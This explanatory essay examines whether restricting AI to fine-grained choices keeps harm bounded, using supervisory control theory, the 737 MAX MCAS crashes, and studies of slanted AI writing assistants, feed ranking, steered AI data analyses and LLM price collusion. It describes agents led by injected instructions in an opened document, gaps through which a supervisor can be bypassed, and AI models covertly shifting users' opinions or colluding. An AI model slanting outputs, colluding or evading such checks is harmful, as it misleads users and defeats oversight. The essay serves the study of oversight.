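Tracking every combination of states soon becomes impractical. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combined states. This was one reason Zhong and Wonham proposed a hierarchy in 1990. In it, a manager sees a short summary of the events below and gives commands, and an operator carries them out by disabling detailed events. The editor is in the manager's position if she sees "costs section finished" and "report published" but none of the edits in between.

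For this to work, the manager has to know which reported events she can forbid. Ngo and Seow (2013), in *Command and Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, give the condition, called output-control consistency. If a reported event is classed as controllable in the manager's model, every detailed sequence that can lead to it from the previous report must contain at least one event that the operator can disable. If it is classed as uncontrollable, none of those sequences may contain such an event.

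The event "report published" would fail this condition if the agent could publish the report but the website could also publish it automatically. If the editor ordered no publication tonight, the operator could stop the agent but not the website. Reporting "agent published" and "website published" as separate events fixes this.

Even then, a command may have side effects that the manager didn't expect. In Gu and Zhu's first design, suppose the manager's summary contains only "released normally" and "released during a freeze". The operator can prevent either by forbidding the agent to start a release, so both count as controllable. If the manager forbids only releases during a freeze, the operator has to forbid all releases, because it can't tell at the start which kind will follow. Wonham and colleagues write that the manager may be "chagrined" to find the system more cautious than expected.

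A hierarchy is consistent if the operator can deliver everything the manager's plan allows and prevent what it forbids. In this example, adding "release started" to the summary would make the hierarchy consistent, because the manager's model would then show that the plan allows no releases. But every added detail makes the manager's model larger, and Wonham and colleagues warn that it can end up larger than the detailed model it was meant to simplify.

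Consistency also doesn't help the manager control differences that the summary leaves out. If two histories produce the same summary, every command the manager can give either allows both or forbids both. Suppose the editor sees "passengers section finished" whichever forecast the agent puts first. She can't forbid the misleading order without forbidding the whole section, and if she allows the section, the operator can follow her instructions perfectly and still let the misleading version through.

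A supervisor that allows everything the rules don't forbid makes this worse. In a factory, that permissiveness is usually an advantage because it leaves the machines free to work. But it lets an AI that may have bad aims choose any of the outcomes that each summary covers.

### Supervising a language-model agent

Gu and Zhu place their supervisor between the language model and its tools. The model proposes an action, and software checks whether the current state permits it. The check doesn't depend on wording, so the model can't get a forbidden action approved by rephrasing its request.

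Repeated refusals still take time and money, because each new proposal requires another call to the model. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly, or can first open a document in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Opening the document is harmless in itself, so the least restrictive supervisor allows it. If the agent opens it half the time, and then makes a forbidden request on 99% of its attempts, Gu and Zhu's formula gives an average of 49.5 refusals per task. A stricter supervisor that forbids opening the document would hinder the agent less, with an average of only one refusal per task.

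To choose such extra restrictions, the designers have to estimate how often the agent will propose each action. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, a bad estimate leads to an average of 100 calls where two would have been enough. But a bad estimate can't make the system unsafe, because the extra restrictions only remove actions from a set that was already safe.

The safety proof applies to a model of the system, and Gu and Zhu list four assumptions under which it also holds for the real system. The model has to start in the right state and keep matching the real system, its list of forbidden states has to include everything unsafe, and no action may bypass the supervisor. They consider the most error-prone part to be the software that translates the agent's requests into the model's events. If it mistakes a command to delete the live database for a command to delete a test copy, the supervisor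 may approve the deletion.

Sandboxing can stop an agent from bypassing the supervisor, but it can't ensure that the supervisor receives reports of outside events. If an incident leads to a release freeze and nobody reports it, the supervisor will keep allowing releases.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only which actions occur, in what order and how often, not what they contain. An agent allowed to send one email could send a password to an attacker, and Gu and Zhu leave such cases to a separate check that they do not analyse. They also exclude harm that a person has approved by mistake. For the tram report, their supervisor could ensure that the agent publishes only the draft the editor approved, but it would not detect whether that draft was slanted.

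## The Boeing 737 MAX, where each step was limited and the sum was not

A system can enforce a total limit only if it keeps track of what has already happened. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, did not keep track, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional rule-based software rather than AI, and it had no aims, good or bad.

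The crashes are still relevant to restricted authority because Boeing divided control of the aircraft in a similar way. Pilots decided where to fly, and they could override MCAS with a switch on the control wheel. MCAS only made small adjustments to the tail, each with a maximum size.

### How MCAS moved the tail

A 737 has a small wing at its tail, the horizontal stabilizer, with hinged flaps called elevators along its rear edge. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators. To avoid holding the column for hours, they "trim" the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigation agency, states that the stabilizer can tilt through 17.1 degrees. A cockpit indicator shows its position in units of one degree, with 0 as the extreme nose-down position.

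The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains that in unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing's remedy was software called MCAS. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too steep, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder. It operated only when a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps up.

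MCAS read the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. At low speed it could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds, before stopping.

MCAS reset whenever the pilot released the electric trim switch, even after using it only briefly. If the sensor still indicated a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command of up to 2.5 degrees. Correcting the first movement therefore made a second one possible. KNKT explains that MCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would use the switch to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim, so each activation would start from the same place.

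Boeing also had to weaken an existing safeguard. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS was supposed to move it nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

### A larger step that few people knew about

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where one activation could move the stabilizer by at most about 0.6 degrees. During flight tests, the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the limit for one activation to 2.5 degrees.

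The increase was less reckless than it looks, because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed and has to move further to produce the same result. KNKT reports that Boeing tried a full low-speed activation in a simulator and rated the hazard "minor", while it rated the high-speed version "major". In these tests, MCAS ran to its limit and beyond before the pilots responded, and they could still recover with the elevators alone. The ratings may have been reasonable for one activation in a trimmed aircraft. But if the aircraft then dives and speeds up, a stabilizer that moved 2.5 degrees at low speed is still in that position, where it now has more effect.

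Few people outside Boeing knew of the change. The fullest account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Boeing's safety assessment covered revision C of the MCAS requirements, which had only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft entered service with revision E. Boeing did not update the assessment for either revision, because it considered high speed the critical case.

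The panel found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but had received the information in fragments, through groups that were not in contact. The FAA's technical staff could not have learned from the certification documents how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. Pilots knew even less. Boeing had described MCAS in its draft crew manual but removed the description around the time of revision D, in early 2016.

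FAA staff asked whether the many differences between the MAX and its predecessor might together require a higher level of pilot training. Boeing replied that its earlier projects offered no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted that answer in January 2016. The panel later concluded that the rules for approving changes to an existing aircraft worked well for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effect.

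### Why repetition seemed harmless

In its safety case, Boeing assumed that a pilot would notice a false activation within one second and react within three more. In those four seconds the stabilizer moves 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should easily be able to overcome.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and deliberately wait before correcting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

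Boeing also judged that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would trim the aircraft again after each. This is correct if the crew fully restores the trim each time, but any shortfall carries over to the next cycle. Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the crew recovers 2.0. The aircraft is then half a degree further out of trim after every cycle. After five cycles it is 2.5 degrees out, as far as one uncorrected activation would move it, and the sixth activation takes it to 5 degrees before the crew can respond. If the stabilizer started at 6 units, the eighth activation would bring it to 0, the end of its range.

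A pilot could easily leave a shortfall of that size. With the flaps up, the pilot's switch moved the stabilizer at only 0.2 degrees a second, more slowly than MCAS did, so undoing a full nine-second activation took 12.5 seconds. A pilot who held the switch for as long as MCAS had run would have recovered about 1.85 of the 2.5 degrees.

The guidance Boeing followed also allowed for less than a full recovery. It said pilots would act at once to "reduce or eliminate" heavy forces on the column, for example by trimming. Reducing the forces is enough to survive one activation, but if the activations repeat, the crew has to eliminate the forces each time.

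### The Lion Air recording

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high because an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the electric trim. They landed safely in Jakarta but did not report that they had switched off the trim.

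The aircraft took off again the next morning with 189 people on board. According to KNKT's reconstruction of the flight, when the crew first raised the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The crew then lowered the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive until they raised them again three minutes later.

Over about the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times while the captain was flying. Each time, he interrupted it and trimmed back, and the readings after his corrections ranged from 4.5 to 6.3 units. No activation lasted more than about seven seconds or moved the stabilizer more than about 1.9 degrees. Their logged durations add up to about 96 seconds, which at 0.27 degrees a second comes to 26 degrees, one and a half times the stabilizer's entire range. The captain reversed nearly all of this movement by holding his trim switch for a total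 of about two minutes.

He then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer had spent the previous minutes reading a checklist and talking to air traffic control. He began with a short correction that brought the stabilizer to 5.4 units, but his later corrections were much too small:

| Activation since the flaps last came up | Pilot flying | Nose-down movement | Pilot's correction | Units afterwards |
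|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Captain | 6 s | 8 s | 6.3 |
| 16th | Captain | 7 s | 9 s | 5.4 |
| 21st | Captain | 5 s | 3 s | 4.8 |
| 22nd | First officer | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 |
| 23rd | First officer | 3 s | 5 s | 3.4 |
| 24th | First officer | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 |
| 25th | First officer | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 before the correction |

In 47 seconds the stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3. The four activations moved it nose-down by about 5.9 degrees in total, and the first officer reversed about 0.8 degrees of that. The largest single movement was 2.1 degrees, so every activation stayed within the step limit. By the end the first officer was pulling the column with 93 pounds of force, more than the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed pull. The aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and it hit the sea seconds later, killing everyone on board.

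The captain lost less than a tenth of a degree per cycle on average, and the first officer lost well over a degree, so neither matched the example of half a degree per cycle. For five minutes, the only limit on the total loss was the captain pressing a switch, and he had no reason to know that the aircraft depended on it.

Boeing had expected crews to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabilizer" and to follow the procedure for switching off the electric trim. But MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed, so the crew faced 21 short movements, which were probably harder to recognise than one long one. Some automatic movement was also normal, because a different function moves the stabilizer during many normal climbs. The bad sensor also set off a distracting stall warning that shook the captain's column for most of the flight, and his speed and altitude displays disagreed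 with the first officer's. KNKT found that the crew never identified the problem as a runaway stabilizer.

The accumulated error also made the remedy harder to use. After switching off the electric trim, a crew has to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim. Switching off the electric trim early, as the previous crew had done, was therefore much safer than waiting.

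### One activation and a limit on position

On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. False data from an angle-of-attack sensor had again activated MCAS. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, for 20 months according to Flightradar24.

The FAA found that each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a set increment "regardless of the current position of the stabilizer". Several commands together could therefore put the aircraft so far out of trim that the crew could not hold the nose up with the elevators alone.

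Boeing's redesign changed three things about when and how far MCAS may act:

- It compares both sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep. A pilot can interrupt it with the trim switch, but afterwards it may use only what is left of the original allowance.
- It stops if the stabilizer reaches a position beyond which the pilot might not be able to control the aircraft with the column alone.

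After the second change, the pilot's corrections no longer renewed the allowance. On its own, this change would still have been a kind of step limit, because a sensor that swung between high and low readings could have started a new event with every swing. The new software filters out such readings and reverses its own movement when the angle falls.

The limit on position covers anything that gets past those protections. It depends on where the stabilizer is, regardless of how many commands moved it there. In Simplex terms, Boeing had defined a safe region, with a pilot pulling on the column as the fallback controller. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

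### A bad restriction or a bad idea

A defender of restricted authority could say that the step limit had little to do with the crashes. If MCAS had compared its two sensors, it would not have acted on the bad reading that led to the Lion Air crash. If Boeing had told pilots about MCAS, they might have switched off the electric trim in time. If the FAA had examined the low-speed version properly, the plane might never have reached airlines with those flaws. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

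Investigators disagreed about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, blamed "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS, caused by a false sensor reading. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, argued that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time.

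By then pilots had some information. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement. The agency was encouraged that another crew had landed the Lion Air aircraft safely the evening before the crash, and it concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of MCAS could work out what to do. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators required airlines to pass on written instructions but not to provide formal training. The Ethiopian crew crashed four months after the FAA's order. Better training might have saved them, but the second crash is a reason to doubt any design that needs a correct human response within seconds.

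Failed sensors made MCAS act when it should not have, but each activation could move the stabilizer by only 2.5 degrees, and in Boeing's simulator tests pilots recovered from a single false activation with the elevators alone. Even with the same bad sensor, manual and approval process, an MCAS that could act only once would probably have left the Lion Air crew with an aircraft they could fly. Comparing the sensors would probably have saved them too, but only because this particular fault made the sensors disagree. A limit on the stabilizer's position also protects against faults nobody has thought of, provided the limit itself works.

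The defender is right that the case does not show that restriction fails in general, because the FAA and Boeing kept MCAS and restricted it better. Some commenters on the redesign wanted MCAS removed, and others, including families of those who died on Flight 302, had fundamental concerns about its design. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) that the new version met its safety standards and that the aircraft could fly and land safely if MCAS shut down.

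They could do so because the harm had a measurable boundary. Engineers can read the stabilizer's angle directly and calculate how much elevator movement the pilot will need. MCAS was also easy to guard against because it repeated the same mistake and did not search for ways around its limits. It still did as much damage as a component with bad aims might have done, because its errors all moved the stabilizer in the same direction.

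## Experiments in which small choices changed the result

Researchers can't measure an opinion directly, as they can a stabilizer's angle, so they have to compare large groups to find out whether small choices have changed it. They have done this in four kinds of work where people make a coarse choice and software makes the fine-grained ones: writing, ranking posts on social media, analysing data and setting prices.

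The software in these studies had no bad aims of its own. Someone built the slant in, or it arose unplanned. The results therefore bear mainly on the middle version of the claim, that restricted authority limits the combined harm of an AI's choices.

### Phrases a writer may refuse

Autocomplete gives software very limited authority. The writer chooses the topic and the opinion, the software suggests the next few words, and no suggestion enters the text unless the writer accepts it with a key press.

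In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favor social media for about half of these people and oppose it for the others.

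Participants wrote 63% of their sentences with no help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Even so, people with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The opinions in their posts shifted by about half a standard deviation (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average). In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

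Few participants noticed the slant. Only 30% of those whose views the assistant opposed called its suggestions unbalanced, and only 10% of those whose views it supported did. Yet independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. Even if an auditor counted all the others as opposing that side, about a dozen suggestions would usually have been enough to reveal the slant. A writer in the middle of a sentence considers whether a phrase is true and whether it fits, and has no reason to count how many suggestions favor each side.

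Participants leaned towards the assistant's side by about the same amount from their first sentence to their last. The experiment shows that a slanted set of suggestions can shift a text, but it is no evidence that the influence builds up from one suggestion to the next.

Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In one, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and some received AI suggestions that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the attitudes of people who wrote alone. Another group only read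 the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less.

In the other experiment, the team recorded people's opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty weeks beforehand, so it could measure how far each person's views moved. People again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning them about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and telling them about it afterwards did not undo it. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

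In the school-testing experiment, about 30% of the people who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes moved as well. Refusing every fine-grained choice kept the assistant's words out of their essays, but they had still read its arguments while working out their own.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas that an opinionated assistant had suggested. This evidence is not strictly causal, but it fits the tram report, where an editor might delete every exaggeration about the tram and still keep thinking about trams because the AI never raised an interesting possibility about buses.

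### Drafts a writer approves

Many people now let an AI write a whole passage and then approve it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,501 UK adults. For each of three political proposals, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One of three AI models then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the list or the participant's paragraph. Nobody told the models to favour a side. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

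The writers edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

But 10,017 other people, who judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved, rated the same writers as more extreme with AI, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and as more confident, by 7.8 points. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

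These writers could compare the result with the original, which is the protection that seemed to help Quinn's self-torturer. They had written the original only minutes before, and they still let the difference through. They also had little at stake, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check more carefully when a text matters to their work. An editor whose report goes to a city council would probably do better than 23%, but the experiment doesn't show how much better.

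In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more than those who did not see it. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help either.

A check on whole paragraphs worked better. The researchers used their readers' ratings to train a program that predicts how strongly a paragraph will seem to take a side. An AI wrote several versions, and the program picked the one whose predicted score was closest to that of the writer's own text. This cut the extra extremeness from 7.4 points to 3.4. But it made writers seem less clear and less confident, and writers preferred the AI's version only 49% of the time, down from 59%. A company that sells a writing tool may therefore lose customers if it makes the tool keep closer to the writer's own position.

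Using several models would not have cancelled the distortion, because it went in the same direction for all three on nearly every measure. Across people, the distortion can cancel out on some measures but not others. If AI makes left-wing writers sound further left and right-wing writers sound further right, the average opinion may stay the same while the two sides seem further apart.

### The order of posts in a feed

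On a social network, users choose whom to follow, and software decides which posts come first and often adds posts from accounts they do not follow. It is hard to object to any of the software's individual choices, because somebody did write the post and some post has to come first.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the order of posts on X without the company's help. The experiment involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party, and flagged any post with at least four.

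For a week, the extension pushed the flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more to others'. Participants then rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with people whose feeds had not changed, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility.

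When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day had roughly as large an effect as demoting 85, so the number of choices was a poor guide to their combined effect. The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown how long the change in warmth lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in that survey.

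During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. In related experiments, they removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. The changes altered what people saw, but *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) summarises the results as showing no detectable effect on political attitudes, including polarisation.

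Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, may have found out why. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some users had to switch feeds and others kept the feed they had, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

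Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect, as on Facebook. Turning it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

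The difference probably arose because people who switched to the algorithm began to follow accounts it had shown them, especially those of conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it. The software's fine-grained choices had changed whom people followed, which was supposed to be their own decision. However, people had picked their original feed themselves, so the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

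The lean behind this was slight. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts gained a little too. If each post were independent, an auditor who already knew the lower figure would need about 1,300 posts for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Piccardi's participants saw 158 posts a day, so one user would scroll past that many in about eight days. But users have no second feed to compare theirs with. Gauthier and colleagues could make the comparison because they captured both versions for the same people.

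### Different answers from the same data

Scientists can use the same dataset to study the same question and get different answers. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and his colleagues gave one dataset to 29 teams, and many similar projects, called "many-analyst" studies, have followed. The teams make dozens of decisions that seem minor, such as which records to exclude, and they can reach opposite conclusions.

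*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes an experiment in which people fixed the hypothesis, the data and the quantity to estimate. AI agents decided how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which other factors to control for and which statistical model to use. Each agent then had to state whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

*ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that the agents' estimates and conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. The researchers could also steer the results by changing the underlying model or the "persona", an instruction that describes what sort of analyst the agent should be. This worked even among analyses with sound methods, and a separate AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports to be sound. A reviewer who examined one complete analysis, or only one decision within it, could therefore correctly approve it and still miss that the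 set of analyses leaned one way.

The researchers also tried to sort the agents' decisions into a fixed list of categories. About a third of 1,120 items did not fit any category, and in one case a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to reserve the important choices for people, because they can reserve only the choices they have thought of.

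*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a more direct test of steering, in which researchers gave agents personas with opposing prior beliefs and had them analyse the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents tried different kinds of analysis and often reported opposite conclusions. Human researchers have shown a similar pattern when given the same data on whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Those who opposed immigration tended to find that it does, and those who favoured it tended to find the reverse.

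A small bias matters more in a study than in an opinion survey because a study usually ends in a yes-or-no conclusion. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If ten decisions each move the estimate by a fifth of a standard error in the same direction, together they can turn an estimate of zero into a significant effect.

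When agents have not been told to favor a particular result, much of the variation may be closer to chance. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) shows that a language model can produce different results on the same task with identical settings. The researchers recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. This reveals random variation, but not a bias that the runs share. They tested only one task, and the models could not revise their code after seeing the results, which analysts normally do.

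AI also makes this kind of bias easier to expose. Organising 29 teams of scientists takes a lot of work, but a city could have AI agents forecast the tram's passenger numbers hundreds of times, half with a persona that likes trams and half with one that doesn't. If the forecasts range from 20,000 to 45,000 trips a day, the council should see that range. Running the extra forecasts is inexpensive, so the city has little excuse for publishing only one.

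### Prices that two programs set

A seller who uses pricing software chooses the goal, usually profit, and perhaps a lowest and highest price. The software then sets the prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after such software became widely available to them in 2017.

The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt the software may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as facing tougher competition. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which make a station more likely to adopt the software for reasons less related to local conditions.

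Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins only at stations with a competitor nearby. In a 2020 version of the work, they reported that in places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one station adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. For example, a margin of 10 cents a litre would rise to 12.8 cents, adding €1.40 to the price of 50 litres.

An owner who checked each price would have found nothing wrong, since each was ordinary for petrol. A thorough audit of one company might also have missed the problem, because the software had no measurable effect on margins when the station across the road did not use it. The harm came from the interaction between two sets of small choices, and no single owner had authority over both.

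Data from real stations cannot show why the programs kept prices up. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers traced part of this to the models' tendency to avoid starting a price war.

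Innocuous-looking phrases in the instructions substantially affected how far prices rose. A shopkeeper who writes those instructions is making the coarse choice, but would have no reason to think that the wording of an ordinary sentence could cost customers money. Leaving the coarse choice to people doesn't help much if they can't tell which parts of it matter.

### What lasts and what fades

Most of the writing experiments measured people within an hour of a single task, while real users may keep the same assistant for years. These measurements don't establish that a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation in one session would add up to an enormous shift after a hundred.

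The best test so far, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), suggests otherwise. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot and had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

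Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from chance. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted 1% of the votes and the open conversation 21%. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the hidden effect was growing. Users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions didn't move any further.

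Part of the explanation is that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users never saw it do so. When it did, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder might lose them.

This does not contradict the autocomplete experiments, in which everyone wrote about the disputed topic and the assistant could slant nearly every suggestion. Velez and colleagues also found a larger effect when they concentrated the influence in that way. Before the main experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The influence is also concentrated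 when a councillor reads a report about a tram, and if the vote is the following week, a laboratory effect that lasts a few weeks is reason enough to worry.

Over longer use, much depends on how quickly the effects fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI had a persuasive effect of 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards. Five to ten months later, the effect on the same people was 1.9 points, or about 14% of the original, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

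Fading can put a ceiling on drift. Suppose a chatbot gives someone's opinion a small push of size e once a month, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives each month. The total then approaches:

e + re + r²e + … = e / (1 − r)

If opinions fade at a steady rate and 14% of a push survives ten months, the fraction r that survives each month is about 0.82, and the total never exceeds about 5.6e however long monthly pushes continue. If instead most of the effect disappears within weeks and the last 14% is permanent, ten years of monthly pushes would leave about 17e. A single follow-up cannot distinguish these possibilities. Repeated pushes may also have less effect, as the flat results in Velez's experiment suggest, so neither figure is a forecast.

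Some things do not fade at all. An edit stays in a file until somebody removes it, much as the stabilizer stayed where MCAS had left it. X's users went on seeing posts from accounts they had followed weeks before. In each kind of work, the evidence that would reveal a lean is also different from what a reviewer of single choices sees:

| Work | What a reviewer of one choice sees | What would reveal the lean | What can preserve the effect |
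|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | A reasonable phrase | Many suggestions, sorted by the side they favour | The finished text |
| Approved drafts | A fluent version of the writer's view | Other people's ratings of the draft and the original | The finished text |
| Feeds | A genuine post | The same user's feed with and without the algorithm | The accounts the user follows |
| Data analysis | A defensible decision | Many runs under different instructions | The published conclusion |
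| Pricing | An ordinary price | Margins before and after both sellers adopt the software | Each program's response to the other |

A councillor's enthusiasm for the tram may well wear off within a year of reading the report, but by then the council will have voted. The report will still be on record, and the next consultant to study the route will probably start from its passenger forecast.

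## Whether people keep hold of the coarse choices

Restricting an AI's authority to fine-grained choices protects people only if they actually make the coarse ones. People can keep the right to decide long after they have lost most of their influence over the decision. The council, for example, has the legal right to decide on the tram, but its reasons may come almost entirely from a report whose details an AI settled.

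### What a human supervisor does

In the 1960s, engineers wanted people on Earth to operate vehicles and mechanical arms on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel there and back, so an operator who steered continuously would be reacting to old pictures. William Ferrell, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that people coped with such delays by making a small movement, waiting to see the result, then making another. In 1967 he and his colleague Thomas Sheridan proposed that the operator send a goal instead, and that a computer at the other end do the rapid sensing and correcting.

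Sheridan called this human supervisory control. It is separate from Ramadge and Wonham's theory, in which the supervisor can only forbid. In *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992), he gave the person five jobs: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring its work, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result.

Restricting an AI's authority leaves planning and instructing to people, but they can't do those well for long without the other three. If the editor writes an outline and publishes the AI's draft without checking it, she will plan the next report without knowing where her last outline left room for slant.

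Sheridan also helped develop a ten-level scale of automation. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. The person has the final say at all three levels but has less and less influence over the options.

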